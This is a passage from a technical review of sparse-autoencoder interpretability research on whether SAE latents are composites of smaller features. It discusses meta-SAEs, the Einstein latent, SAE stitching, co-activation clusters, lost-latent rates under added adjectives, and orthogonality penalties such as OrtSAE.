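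By default, a feature's strength varies by only about a tenth around its average, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The ratio between the two is therefore nearly fixed, so a combined parent-and-child latent fits well. When the researchers increased the variation, the latents' directions matched the true features better for every type of SAE, and ordinary L1 SAEs matched them best, which the researchers could not explain. F1 fell at the same time, perhaps partly because the formula for strengths sets negative values to zero. At the highest setting, about a third of occurrences have a strength of exactly zero, which no SAE could detect.

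*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) looked for a threshold in the co-occurrence rate. The toy data had 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three active at a time, and the SAE had 2,048 latents. With the paper's own training algorithm, the SAE clearly recovered features only when the paper's measure of co-occurrence was below 1/√n, or 0.0625 for n = 256 features. The result concerns failed recovery, so it doesn't show whether latents above the threshold were composites.

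*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* trained 200 SAEs to find where merging begins, but they recovered almost no features and merged no pairs. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and the test varied how many of them were in parent-child pairs. Raising the share of paired features from none to all lowered the median cosine between a feature and its closest latent only from 0.58 to 0.47. Some of that decline may come from frequency, because children in these pairs were also 32 times rarer than other features. Doubling the dictionary width from 256 to 512 had a larger effect, raising the median from 0.57 to 0.71. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained in the usual way on small batches, covered every planned setting, including independent features with more latents than features. They also produced no full recoveries and no merges.

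This is weak evidence against composites. A latent counted as a merge only if it was almost exactly a weighted sum of two features, which excluded mixtures of three or more. The SAEs also activated far too many latents at once, so they never reached the sparse solutions in which theory predicts merging. Conjecture's data had half as many features per dimension and fewer active at a time, which may be why its SAEs succeeded.

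### Which conditions lose the parts

The table below covers SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights unless noted. "Narrow", "matched" and "wide" mean fewer latents than features, the same number, and more. The table omits the colour-and-shape experiment, where some features exclude each other, and the tests with an L0 that is too low, where SAEs mixed correlated features even at matched width. It also omits pairs of features that only occur together, since no SAE can separate them if their strengths keep a fixed ratio.

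| Features | Strengths | Narrow | Matched | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Fixed | Separate latents for the features that fit | Separate latents | Separate latents, plus one composite in direction and firing |
| Independent | Varying | No evidence | Separate latents in Conjecture's data; neither parts nor pairs in the more crowded data | Neither parts nor pairs in the crowded data |
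| Correlated | Fixed | Composite directions | Separate latents in one test; absorption in another, depending on the penalty | No evidence |
| Correlated | Varying | Detection slightly worse as correlation rises; composites not counted | Separate latents on average | Separate latents on average; spare latents not examined |
| One never without the other | Fixed | Composite directions | Child's latent has a composite direction | Separate latents in a tied SAE; no evidence for others |
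| One never without the other | Varying | Imperfect detection; composites not counted | Partial absorption; neither parts nor pairs in the crowded data | Neither parts nor pairs in the crowded data |

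## Breaking down the latents of language-model dictionaries into smaller parts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have to compare its dictionaries with one another. One approach is to test whether the decoder directions of a wide SAE are sparse sums of a much smaller set of directions. Bussmann, Pearce, Leask and colleagues tried this in a 2024 LessWrong post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. Leask and colleagues, much the same group, developed it further in their paper on canonical units.

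### A dictionary of decoder directions

A meta-SAE is an SAE that learns from the decoder directions of a finished SAE, one for each latent, instead of from activation vectors. It has its own latents, called meta-latents, and it reconstructs each decoder direction d as a sum of a few of their directions:

d ≈ b + g₁m₁ + g₂m₂ + …

Here mⱼ is the direction of meta-latent j, gⱼ is its activation and b is a constant offset.

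Both publications used the residual stream entering layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The SAE had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE learned from one vector for each. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active per vector, so each meta-latent contributed to about 85 latents on average. *MetaSAEs*, which adds a similar second dictionary to the training of the first, points out that such a small dictionary can't memorise individual directions and has to learn ones that many latents share.

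The meta-SAE in the paper explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, so its reconstruction error for a typical latent is about two-thirds as long as the direction itself.

The researchers chose the number of meta-latents and an average of four per latent after limited experimentation, based on reconstruction and interpretability. The method has no rule for choosing these values. They note that a meta-SAE as wide as the original SAE would learn the original latents again, so the decomposition depends on the meta-SAE being smaller.

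### The Einstein latent

One latent in the SAE fires on references to Albert Einstein. The post lists the meta-latents that reconstruct its direction, next to the latents of a much narrower SAE that point in the most similar directions:

| Meta-latents for Einstein | Activation | Closest latents in the SAE of width 3,072 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Economics, maths or physics | 0.39 |
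| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | WikiLeaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

The six meta-latents make up only part of the direction. They would account for about 37% of its squared length if they were at right angles to one another, or about 55% if the average cosine between them were 0.1. The researchers acknowledge the gap and say the rest may be something unique to Einstein or may decompose further.

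The parts also relate to the whole in different ways. In the Einstein latent, "scientist" describes the man and "starts with E" describes his name, while the physics part is about electricity and energy rather than relativity, which the researchers attribute to relativity being a rarer topic. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and cities in California, though the cities are at best an association. The researchers call their examples slightly cherry-picked. The most frequently used meta-latent, active on 2% of the latents, had no clear meaning.

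They argue that a model that represents Einstein probably also represents Germanness, physics and fame. Because Einstein always entails these, the sparsest solution is a single Einstein latent that adds all of them at once. This folded latent loses no information as long as their proportions stay fixed.

The Einstein latent differs from the paper's main illustration, a latent for "blue square", whose parts are independent. Einstein is always a scientist, and this kind of dependence is the pattern behind feature absorption. If absorption is the cause, the SAE's own latents for scientists and for Germany should activate weakly or not at all on the word "Einstein". Neither publication reports checking this.

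### Meta-latents and the latents of a smaller SAE

Many meta-latents closely resemble latents of the SAE with 3,072 latents, trained on activations in the usual way. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from narrower SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that the latents of larger SAEs are compositions of latents from smaller ones.

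However, the meta-SAE and the narrower SAE group the wide SAE's latents differently. The researchers linked pairs of latents that share a meta-latent, then separately linked the same number of pairs that are close to the same latent of the narrower SAE. Only about 29% of the links coincided. A commenter suggested that the two kinds of dictionary differ partly because a meta-SAE gives every decoder direction equal weight, while an ordinary SAE gives more weight to whatever is common in text.

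In another run, the researchers trained one meta-SAE on eight SAEs at once, with widths from 768 to 98,304. At width 24,576, one latent fires on the word "talk", and a single meta-latent for talking and speaking describes it. At width 49,152, seven narrower latents replace it. Most combine the same meta-latent with others, such as those for verbs used as nouns or verbs that begin a command. This fits Till's account of the "the" latents as a shared part plus a context. But the researchers suspect that pooling the SAEs helped to produce this pattern, because a direction found in several of them appears several times in the training set, which increases the benefit of giving it a meta-latent.

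Decomposing a latent well into the latents of narrower SAEs doesn't settle which dictionary contains the more basic units. Suppose each latent for a particular scientist, such as Einstein, points halfway between a "scientist" direction and a direction of its own, and that these individual directions are perpendicular to each other and to "scientist". A "scientist" meta-latent then reproduces half the squared length of any one scientist's latent. But a sum of four scientists' latents reproduces 80% of the squared length of "scientist", because their individual directions make up a smaller share of the sum. By this measure, the four latents are better parts for "scientist" than "scientist" is for any of them. A meta-SAE finds the general direction because it has few meta-latents and must reuse them.

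### Stitching two SAEs together

SAE stitching, the other technique in the paper, adds latents from a wide SAE to a narrower one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information that the narrower SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something the narrower SAE already represents. They call it a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the narrower SAE.

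Sorting the latents by cosine similarity avoids testing all combinations, which would take too long. In GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent of the narrower SAE is below 0.7. When the width doubled from 768 to 1,536, 657 of the wider SAE's latents were novel, including one for the phrase "make sure". This is good evidence that narrow SAEs miss some information entirely.

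The evidence on whether latents are atomic comes from the reconstruction latents that have several parents, meaning several close counterparts in the narrower SAE.

But the threshold makes stitching a poor detector of composites. A latent that is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it barely counts as having two parents. An equal mixture of three has a cosine of 0.58 with each and counts as novel. The Einstein latent, for example, has a cosine of at most 0.39 with any latent of the 3,072-wide SAE, so stitching classes it as new information, although the meta-SAE breaks it into parts that resemble that SAE's latents. Both results can be right if the latent contains familiar parts plus something specific to Einstein. Latents with several parents may mostly be cases where the parents already overlapped. For Gemma-2-2B, Leask and colleagues used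 a threshold of 0.4, at which an equal mixture of up to six perpendicular directions would still match all of its parts.

### Whether any small dictionary would find parts

A dictionary with 2,304 directions might be flexible enough to decompose anything, so the researchers also tested a meta-SAE with its decoder fixed at random directions. They report the result only in a plot, but it can be estimated. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for about 5% of a given vector's squared length. The trained meta-SAE explains 55%, so it found directions that the latents share.

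This baseline rules out only the weakest alternative, because almost any structure in the decoder directions would let a trained dictionary beat a random one. A stricter control would train the meta-SAE on random vectors with the same covariance as the decoder directions, meaning they spread out to the same extent along the same axes. If decoder directions crowd into a small part of the space, a small dictionary could describe them fairly well even if no latent were built from parts. No one appears to have published this control, or one with shuffled decoder directions.

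Another missing comparison is with clustering. *stefanhex's shortform* reports a weekend experiment with k-means, which replaces each vector with the centre of its group. It explained 72–87% of the variance in language-model activations, about as much as plain SAEs, although better SAEs explained more. K-means doesn't combine parts, so high explained variance isn't evidence of composition. If k-means came close to explaining 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, the 55% result would mainly reflect families of similar latents. The Einstein latent's fairly even weights, from 0.31 down to 0.19, suggest that it isn't merely a member of one family, but this is only one example.

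Leask and colleagues also tested whether the decompositions make sense. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options described random latents. Telling the Einstein latent from the Edison latent, which have a cosine similarity of 0.47, would have been harder. GPT-4o-mini had also written each meta-latent's description after reading about all the latents it is active on, including the one being tested, but this probably helped little because there are about 85 latents per meta-latent.

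Later work gives more reason for caution about such scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings, automatic explanations and common quality scores failed to separate SAEs for trained language models from SAEs for models with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder was frozen at its random starting values. The frozen versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The 73% still shows that latents with shared meta-latents have related meanings, since random groupings should score near 20%, but it doesn't show that the network stores those meanings as separate parts.

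A commenter on the original post argued that a small meta-SAE might work even on an ideal SAE if it could ignore rare properties with little penalty. One of the researchers replied that an ideal SAE's features would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. That answer depends on a network's real features being unrelated in direction. Bricken and colleagues, however, conjectured that networks pack features with similar effects close together. On their view, a network could have an Einstein feature that points partly towards "scientist" because both lead to similar predictions. A perfect SAE would reproduce this overlap, and a meta-SAE would break the Einstein latent down in the same way.

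Comparing dictionaries with a meta-SAE avoids some of these problems. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of a BatchTopK SAE, compared with 42% for a Matryoshka SAE. Overlap from the network itself should be similar for both, so the difference probably comes from how the SAEs were trained. The Matryoshka SAE's 42% could come from composition or real overlap between features.

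### What the directions leave open

A meta-SAE uses neither the SAE's encoder nor any text, so it can't show when a latent fires. Three latents could have the same decoder direction even if one fires only on red triangles, another on anything red or triangular, and the third on a single word for a red triangle. The meta-SAE would decompose all three identically.

*Exploring decomposability of SAE features*, an informal post prompted by the meta-SAE work, tests whether latents fire on sentences about parts of their descriptions. Its author sampled latents from Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and asked ChatGPT to divide each latent's description into five components and write three sentences for each. About 35% of the latents fired on sentences for all five components, and the author calls these cleanly decomposable. But firing on each component separately shows that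 a latent is broad rather than conjunctive, since a conjunctive latent should stay silent on sentences that contain only one component. Around a third of the latents never fired, though often for uninteresting reasons, such as ChatGPT describing curly braces instead of writing any.

The original post also tested whether the parts have separate effects on the model. Given three options for each attribute of Tokyo, GPT-2 ranked Japan, Japanese, Asia and the yen highest. When the researchers switched off the Tokyo latent and switched on the Paris latent, all four answers changed to those for Paris. They then edited Tokyo's direction by removing some of its meta-latents and adding some from Paris. One edit changed the language to French and the currency to the euro but left Tokyo in Japan and Asia. Swapping whole latents had not allowed such a partial change, so the meta-latents divide the direction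 into pieces that affect the model differently.

The labels don't explain the edits well, however. This edit removed the meta-latents for city references, names starting with T and references to Japan, but Japan remained the top answer for the country. It was about 2.7 times as likely as France, down from about 330 times. The researchers could move Tokyo to France by adding the meta-latent for words containing "-us", but they found this explanation unsatisfying. They found the edits by trying all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents, and could still produce only some combinations of attributes. GPT-2 is also poor at this task and never gave any of the answers a probability above 0.01%. The experiment covered three cities, and the researchers describe it as an informal case study.

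The directions' effects may also not add up in later layers. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that although an SAE's decoder adds its latents' contributions, later computation can make them reinforce or suppress one another. So even if the direction for Einstein were a near-perfect sum of six parts, its effect on the model could differ from the sum of the six parts' separate effects.

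### No canonical width

From these results, Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width lets an SAE learn a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. They advise researchers to try several widths and choose one that suits the task. In their own tests, no width was best at everything. They trained simple classifiers that used one latent to detect a known property, such as the language of a text or whether a product review is positive, and the effect of width on accuracy varied between data sets. In a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, scores generally fell as SAEs grew, but not steadily. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and say that their methods identify neither such units nor the right width for a task.

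The evidence supports some parts of this conclusion better than others. There is strong evidence that narrow SAEs are incomplete for the two models studied. Uniqueness held up better than the conclusion suggests, since 94% of latents had a close match in another GPT-2 SAE of the same width. The evidence that the latents of wide SAEs aren't atomic comes from the meta-SAE, which covers only one small model and leaves almost half of the variance unexplained.

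The experiments also varied the width of the GPT-2 SAEs from 3,072 to 98,304 latents while keeping sparsity almost constant, at 42 to 44 active latents per token. The wider SAEs had room for more features but could not use more of them at once, and the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and of Peng and colleagues suggest that this favours composites. The GPT-2 results are good evidence that widening an SAE doesn't remove composite directions if its sparsity stays the same, but they don't cover SAEs whose width and number of active latents both increase.

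Bussmann, the joint first author of the canonical-units paper, has since become more optimistic. In the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues argue that simple changes to training can mitigate failures that researchers had considered fundamental barriers to using SAEs, and that larger dictionaries can then keep both general and specific features. They still attribute composition to the standard training objective rather than poor optimisation. Nobody appears to have reported whether the Einstein latent separates into its parts in a GPT-2 SAE with a larger L0.

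## Which latents fire when concepts are combined in text

Decoder directions don't show when latents fire, so researchers have to run text through the model to find out whether "yellow shovel" activates one combined latent or separate latents for "yellow" and "shovel".

### Graphs of latents that fire together

In a 2024 project, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents that tend to fire on the same token. They used public SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small (layers 0 and 8) and Gemma-2-2B (layers 0, 12, 18 and 21). For layer 8 of GPT-2, they compared SAEs of seven widths, from 768 to 49,152 latents.

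For each pair of latents, they counted the tokens on which both fire. Raw counts favour latents that fire on almost everything, so they divided each count by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two fires. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is 1 for latents that always fire together and 0 for latents that never do. They then linked latents that fire together in a graph and removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 latents.

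Most latents had no lines connecting them to others, and "a small fraction" formed clusters. Many pairs fired together less often than they would if the latents were independent, and some more often.

A latent without lines may still be correlated with others. Suppose that two latents each fire on one token in 1,000 and fire together on one token in 100,000. That is ten times as often as chance predicts, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.005. Latents for "yellow" and "shovel" would probably look like this, since each word also appears with many others. The method is better at finding latents that share a large part of their occurrences.

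The size of the text window used to count co-occurrence also matters. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted two latents as occurring together if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens. At this scale, the groups in a Gemma-2-2B SAE correspond to broad kinds of text, such as code and mathematics. Latents in the same group also point in similar directions far more often than expected by chance. Composite latents could cause this. A latent for "the" in mathematics and one for "of" in mathematics never fire on the same token, but they fire in the same documents and would share a mathematics component. However, the same pattern would appear if the network stored related features in similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured.

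Li and colleagues also looked for a more specific sign that latents share parts. If the latents for "red triangle", "red circle", "blue triangle" and "blue circle" were sums of their parts, their directions would form a parallelogram, because red triangle minus red circle would equal blue triangle minus blue circle. Their first search for parallelograms among SAE directions found mostly noise. They suspected that irrelevant properties such as word length were hiding the pattern, and removing those properties made similar shapes much clearer in the model's activations.

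### Latents that need to be read together

The clearest example that Clarke and colleagues found is a cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One latent, the hub, fires in every case, and the others modify it:

| Expression | Active latents besides the hub |
|---|---|
| "one of" | None |
| "one of" with a stated number, as in "one of five members" | "one of n" |
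| "some of" | "some of" |
| "all of" | "all of" |
| "each of", "both of" | "one of n" and "all of" |
| "many of", "most of", "almost all of" | "some of" and "all of" |

The text tends to contain "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent, and "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. The SAE therefore needs no separate latent for "most of". But "most" lies between "some" and "all" on a scale, whereas a red triangle is both red and a triangle, so this case resembles a blend more than a conjunction. In a sparser SAE for the same layer, with about 22 active latents per token instead of 80, a similar cluster of latents separated the expressions more sharply. This agrees with the theory that a tighter limit on active latents favours one latent per combination.

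A cluster in layer 0 of GPT-2 is closer to a true factored code. GPT-2 has different tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front. The cluster has one latent for each day of the week and a hub latent that marks a missing space. Only the Friday latent fires on "Friday" with a space. Without the space, the hub also fires, about as strongly. Eight latents cover all 14 combinations, even though the SAE has an L1 penalty, which should favour a latent for each combination. Tuesdays activate the hub most strongly, so it looks like a second Tuesday latent unless it is viewed alongside the other seven.

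Latents can also fire together because a word is ambiguous. Five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 distinguish uses of "how", such as questions ("How did you guys meet?") and degree ("how difficult this issue is"). On phrases that could be either, such as "how I train you", several are active at once. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this reflects the model's uncertainty about the meaning, but their only evidence is the joint firing. Two active latents may therefore represent two properties that are both present or two possible meanings of an ambiguous word.

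The researchers got these examples by searching for clusters that made sense to them, and they found the Gemma clusters generally less interpretable. The examples show that such groups exist, but not how common they are.

### Fewer clusters in wider dictionaries

Clusters became smaller as the SAEs became wider, and a smaller share of latents belonged to a cluster, although this share eventually levelled off. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke describes the clusters as "a phenomenon of small SAEs with coarse-grained latents". Clarke and colleagues find the trend reassuring because it suggests that researchers can interpret most latents in a wide SAE one at a time.

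Composite latents would also reduce the number of clusters, so fewer clusters could mean either more independent latents or more composite ones. The researchers point out that a small SAE might have separate latents for "red" and "circle", while a larger one might have a latent for "red circle". A red circle would then activate one latent instead of two, and the line between "red" and "circle" would weaken or disappear from the graph. They raise the same possibility about a GPT-2 cluster of five latents that tracks a token's position in the string after a web address such as "twitter.com/". A wider SAE might have a separate latent for each position, so the cluster may not reflect how GPT-2 represents position.

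This trend is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the threshold for removing lines from the graphs separately for each SAE, so that the largest cluster had at most 200 latents. That limit is about a quarter of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.4% of the widest.

Absorption can also hide connections between latents. One Gemma-2-2B cluster fires on the words "two" to "ten" but not on "one". The researchers trained a probe to detect number words, and the latent closest to the probe's direction fires most strongly on "one" but rarely fires together with the cluster's latents. They suspect that the latents for individual numbers have absorbed a shared "number word" feature.

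Joint firing alone doesn't show whether the model uses a group of latents, but researchers can test this by changing the latents. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked Gemma-2-2B latents in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together over the tokens of a prompt. A prompt about the capital of China produced one group of latents for China and another for capital cities. When the researchers switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered "Abuja". In tests on ten countries, swapping the country worked 96% of the time, swapping the relation (such as capital for language) 93%, and swapping both 90%. For tasks that transformed verbs, the figures were only 48%, 23% and 19%.

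The country results suggest that the model uses the country and the relation as separate parts. But for this task, Deng and colleagues chose the groups whose removal gave the most compositional changes, which probably raised the success rates. "China" and "capital" are also different words in the prompt, whereas the dispute about composite latents is mainly about several properties of the same token.

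### A yellow shovel should still be a shovel

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested which latents fire on a single word as its description becomes more specific. They reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should be the union of those that fire on "shovel" alone and those for "yellow".

They first checked that SAEs can behave this way. Their toy data had 10, 50 or 100 features in 50 dimensions, with nearly perpendicular directions. Each feature was present on 20% of inputs, independently of the others and always with strength 1. They trained L1 SAEs with 8 to 100 latents. For each pair of features, they gave each SAE the first feature alone, the second alone, and both together, then compared the latents active on the combined input with the union of those active on the separate inputs.

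The Jaccard similarity between the latents expected to fire and those that did, averaged over all pairs, was mostly between 0.8 and 1. The lowest scores came from narrow SAEs on the data with 10 features, where some expected latents stayed off but few unexpected ones fired. In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, scores were poor when the SAE had far fewer latents than features, but improved sharply once the two numbers were comparable.

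The toy check doesn't rule out composite latents. A pair scores 0 if a combined latent replaces both of its parts, but 100 features form 4,950 pairs, so 50 such latents would lower the average by only about 0.01. An SAE can also get a perfect score for a pair without separating the features, if a single latent fires on either feature and is therefore active on all three inputs. The researchers give a similar warning about very narrow SAEs, in which many inputs may activate the same few latents. The result is still a useful baseline because it shows that most pairs of independent features can follow the union rule.

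The test on language models used 200 nouns and five adjectives for each, such as words for colour, size or condition. Each noun was placed in a sentence like "This is a shovel", and the adjectives were added one at a time. The latents active on the noun were recorded at each step. The main results are for Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with a public SAE of about 16,000 latents. The test was repeated on Gemma 3 models up to 27B, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

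Their measure is the lost-latent rate. After k adjectives, it is

R(k) = (latents active on the bare noun but off after k adjectives) / (latents active on the bare noun)

For example, if 100 latents fire on "shovel" and 35 of them are off in "yellow shovel", R(1) is 0.35. Under the union rule, R(k) would be 0. The actual rates were typically between 20% and 60%. They rose with the number of adjectives and were higher in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half of the noun's latents. The first adjective usually switched off the most latents, and each later one switched off fewer.

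Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to the activations of earlier layers to check whether the lost latents had been active there. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower in the first and last layers.

Bolik and colleagues also looked at the encoder's output for these latents before thresholding. On the noun, about 80% of the previously active latents had values near zero, and few were clearly negative. They conclude that most of these latents were no longer present rather than actively suppressed. For their Gemma SAEs, however, "near zero" includes any value just below the firing threshold, so some of the latents may have changed very little. The pattern also did not hold in Mistral, where almost all of the corresponding latents had clearly negative values.

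### Why the latents switch off

In some SAEs, part of the loss results from their design. A TopK SAE always has k active latents on a token, so any new latent for "yellow" has to replace one that was active on "shovel". If k is 32 and the adjective brings in five new latents, five of the original ones must switch off, a loss of 16%. Bolik and colleagues note that such SAEs can't follow the union rule. Their GPT-2 SAEs are of this type, and few of the latents lost there had values near zero or below, which is consistent with latents that still had positive values but were no longer among the k largest. JumpReLU SAEs, including those for Gemma, can activate more latents on some tokens than on others, so their losses need another explanation.

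The latents for the individual concepts may have been replaced by combined latents, which Bolik and colleagues did not look for. "Yellow shovel" is probably too rare in text to get its own latent in a dictionary of 16,000, and a single new latent is unlikely to replace half of the noun's latents. Broader combinations are more plausible. For example, the SAE may have latents for a noun that comes directly after "a". These would switch off when the first adjective is added and stay off as more are added, which would help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect.

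The near-zero values aren't evidence against combined latents, because a plain latent's value can be exactly 0 when a combined latent replaces it, just as it would be if its feature had disappeared.

A second possibility is absorption, where a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. The researchers argue against this by comparing the Gemma SAEs, which are Matryoshka SAEs and so trained in a way that reduces absorption, with the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. If absorption were the main cause, the Gemma SAEs should behave differently, but lost-latent rates followed broadly the same trends in all the SAEs. This is also some evidence against combined latents, because Matryoshka SAEs seem to have fewer composite directions. However, the SAEs also differ in language model, width and sparsity. Comparing a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary one for the same model would be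 a better test.

Interference is the third explanation. Latents' directions are not exactly perpendicular, so adding "yellow" to the activation may push some of the noun's latents below their thresholds. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of up to 2,000 latent directions to the noun's activation. With only positive amounts, the Gemma SAEs lost about as many latents in some early and middle layers as they did with real adjectives. But interference did not reproduce the increase in losses in deeper layers. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, the random combinations caused high losses whether the amounts were positive, negative or mixed, even though real adjectives had similar effects in all the models.

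They conclude that interference may contribute but can't be the main cause. The random vectors they added were as long as the noun's activation, so adding one perpendicular to it would rotate the activation by 45 degrees. An adjective probably changes the activation much less, so the experiment more likely overstates interference than understates it.

The remaining explanation is that the model's own representation of the noun changes. Some of the latents active on "shovel" may reflect grammar or which words are likely to come next, and these should change when the sentence changes. If so, even a perfect dictionary would break the union rule. This would also explain why the loss grows with depth, since later layers have had more chances to combine the noun with its context.

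In another experiment, they measured how similar two words are by the overlap between the latents active for each, then compared the results with human judgements, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The overlaps were essentially uncorrelated with the human judgements, but agreed much better with the similarities between the model's activations. This also suggests that people's sense that a yellow shovel keeps every property of a shovel may be a poor guide to what the model keeps.

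A real change seems the most likely explanation for much of the loss, but the experiment doesn't measure how many latents switch off when the wording changes without adding a description, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from combining concepts. For example, replacing "This is a shovel" with "Here is a shovel" might also switch off many latents.

### Testing for composite latents directly

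The lost-latent rate counts only the latents that switch off. A test for composites would also have to look at the ones that switch on. Researchers could compare "yellow shovel", "red shovel", "yellow bucket" and "red bucket", and look for latents that fire only on the first. They could then train a probe on the activations to check whether the information about shovels is still there, much as Chanin and colleagues used probes to find absorbed first-letter features. The four explanations predict different results:

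| Explanation | "Shovel" latent | "Yellow" latent | New latent for the pair | "Shovel" information in the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined latent | Off | Off | Yes | Still there |
| Absorption of "shovel" | Off | Can stay on | Yes | Still there |
| Interference | Sometimes off | Sometimes off | Not expected | Still there |
| Change in the model | Off | Can stay on | Not necessarily | Weaker or gone |

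The choice of phrases would also matter, because if sparsity causes combined latents, they should be more common for frequent pairs such as "red wine" than for rare ones such as "purple wine".

Even a latent that passes this test might be an artifact of the dictionary, because firing patterns don't show how the model uses the combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* offers one way to measure that. It keeps or removes the contributions of different subsets of latents, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether the latents' joint effect on the model equals the sum of their separate effects.

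## Training dictionaries to keep the parts separate

If composite latents are a by-product of the training loss, an SAE trained with a different loss should avoid them and still reconstruct the activations about as well. If the network itself stores the combinations, an SAE trained with a loss that forbids composite latents should reconstruct noticeably worse. Till proposed this test and a candidate loss in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, and several groups have since trained SAEs with losses of this kind.

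### Penalising similar directions

Till proposes adding the absolute cosine similarity of every pair of decoder directions to the loss. This penalizes a dictionary with latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle", but not one with latents only for the separate parts. One reader supported the premise with a plot showing that latents in a GPT-2 Small SAE lay much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would.

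Bussmann ran a quick trial in the comments, using an SAE with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model. The penalty summed the average cosine, the average of each latent's highest cosine, and the single highest cosine in the dictionary. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose from about 17 to about 18. Both changes were small, but Bussmann did not report whether the penalty had separated any combined latent into its parts. Anders and colleagues then found that cosine penalties failed in their two-dimensional toy model.

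*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a practical method. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents takes too much computation, so the method randomly divides the latents into eight groups of 8,192 at each training step. Within each group, it finds every latent's highest cosine with another latent, squares it, and adds the average to the loss. Any two latents share a group in about one step in eight. Squaring concentrates the penalty on the most similar pairs, as Till had suggested. Opposite directions incur no penalty, whereas *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared dot product of all pairs.

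If the dictionary contains "red", "triangle" and "red triangle", each of the three latents has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest neighbour and incurs a penalty of 0.5. In the full combined code for colours and shapes, "red triangle" and "red circle" have a cosine of 0.5, so each latent incurs a penalty of 0.25. Separate latents for each colour and shape incur no penalty. But a "red triangle" latent also incurs none if no other latent contains red or triangle, so the penalty only acts on composites that overlap with other latents.

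### Lower composition at little cost

Korznikov and colleagues compared OrtSAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and with a Matryoshka SAE, whose training method the next subsection explains. Their "composition rate" is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE explains, so lower is better. These are their results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with 70 active latents per token:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
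|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in the activations | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Average cosine with the nearest latent | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| Composition rate | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| Absorption rate | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |

The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8B, where the composition rate fell from 0.461 to 0.316. At layer 12 of Gemma, it fell less, by about 15%.

The reconstruction results support the view that the training loss causes much of the overlap. OrtSAE left only about 4% more variance unexplained than the BatchTopK SAE at layer 20. When the researchers replaced the model's layer 12 activations with each SAE's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.453 to 2.531 with the BatchTopK SAE and to 2.532 with OrtSAE. So an SAE can reconstruct these activations almost as well without the high cosines of an ordinary dictionary.

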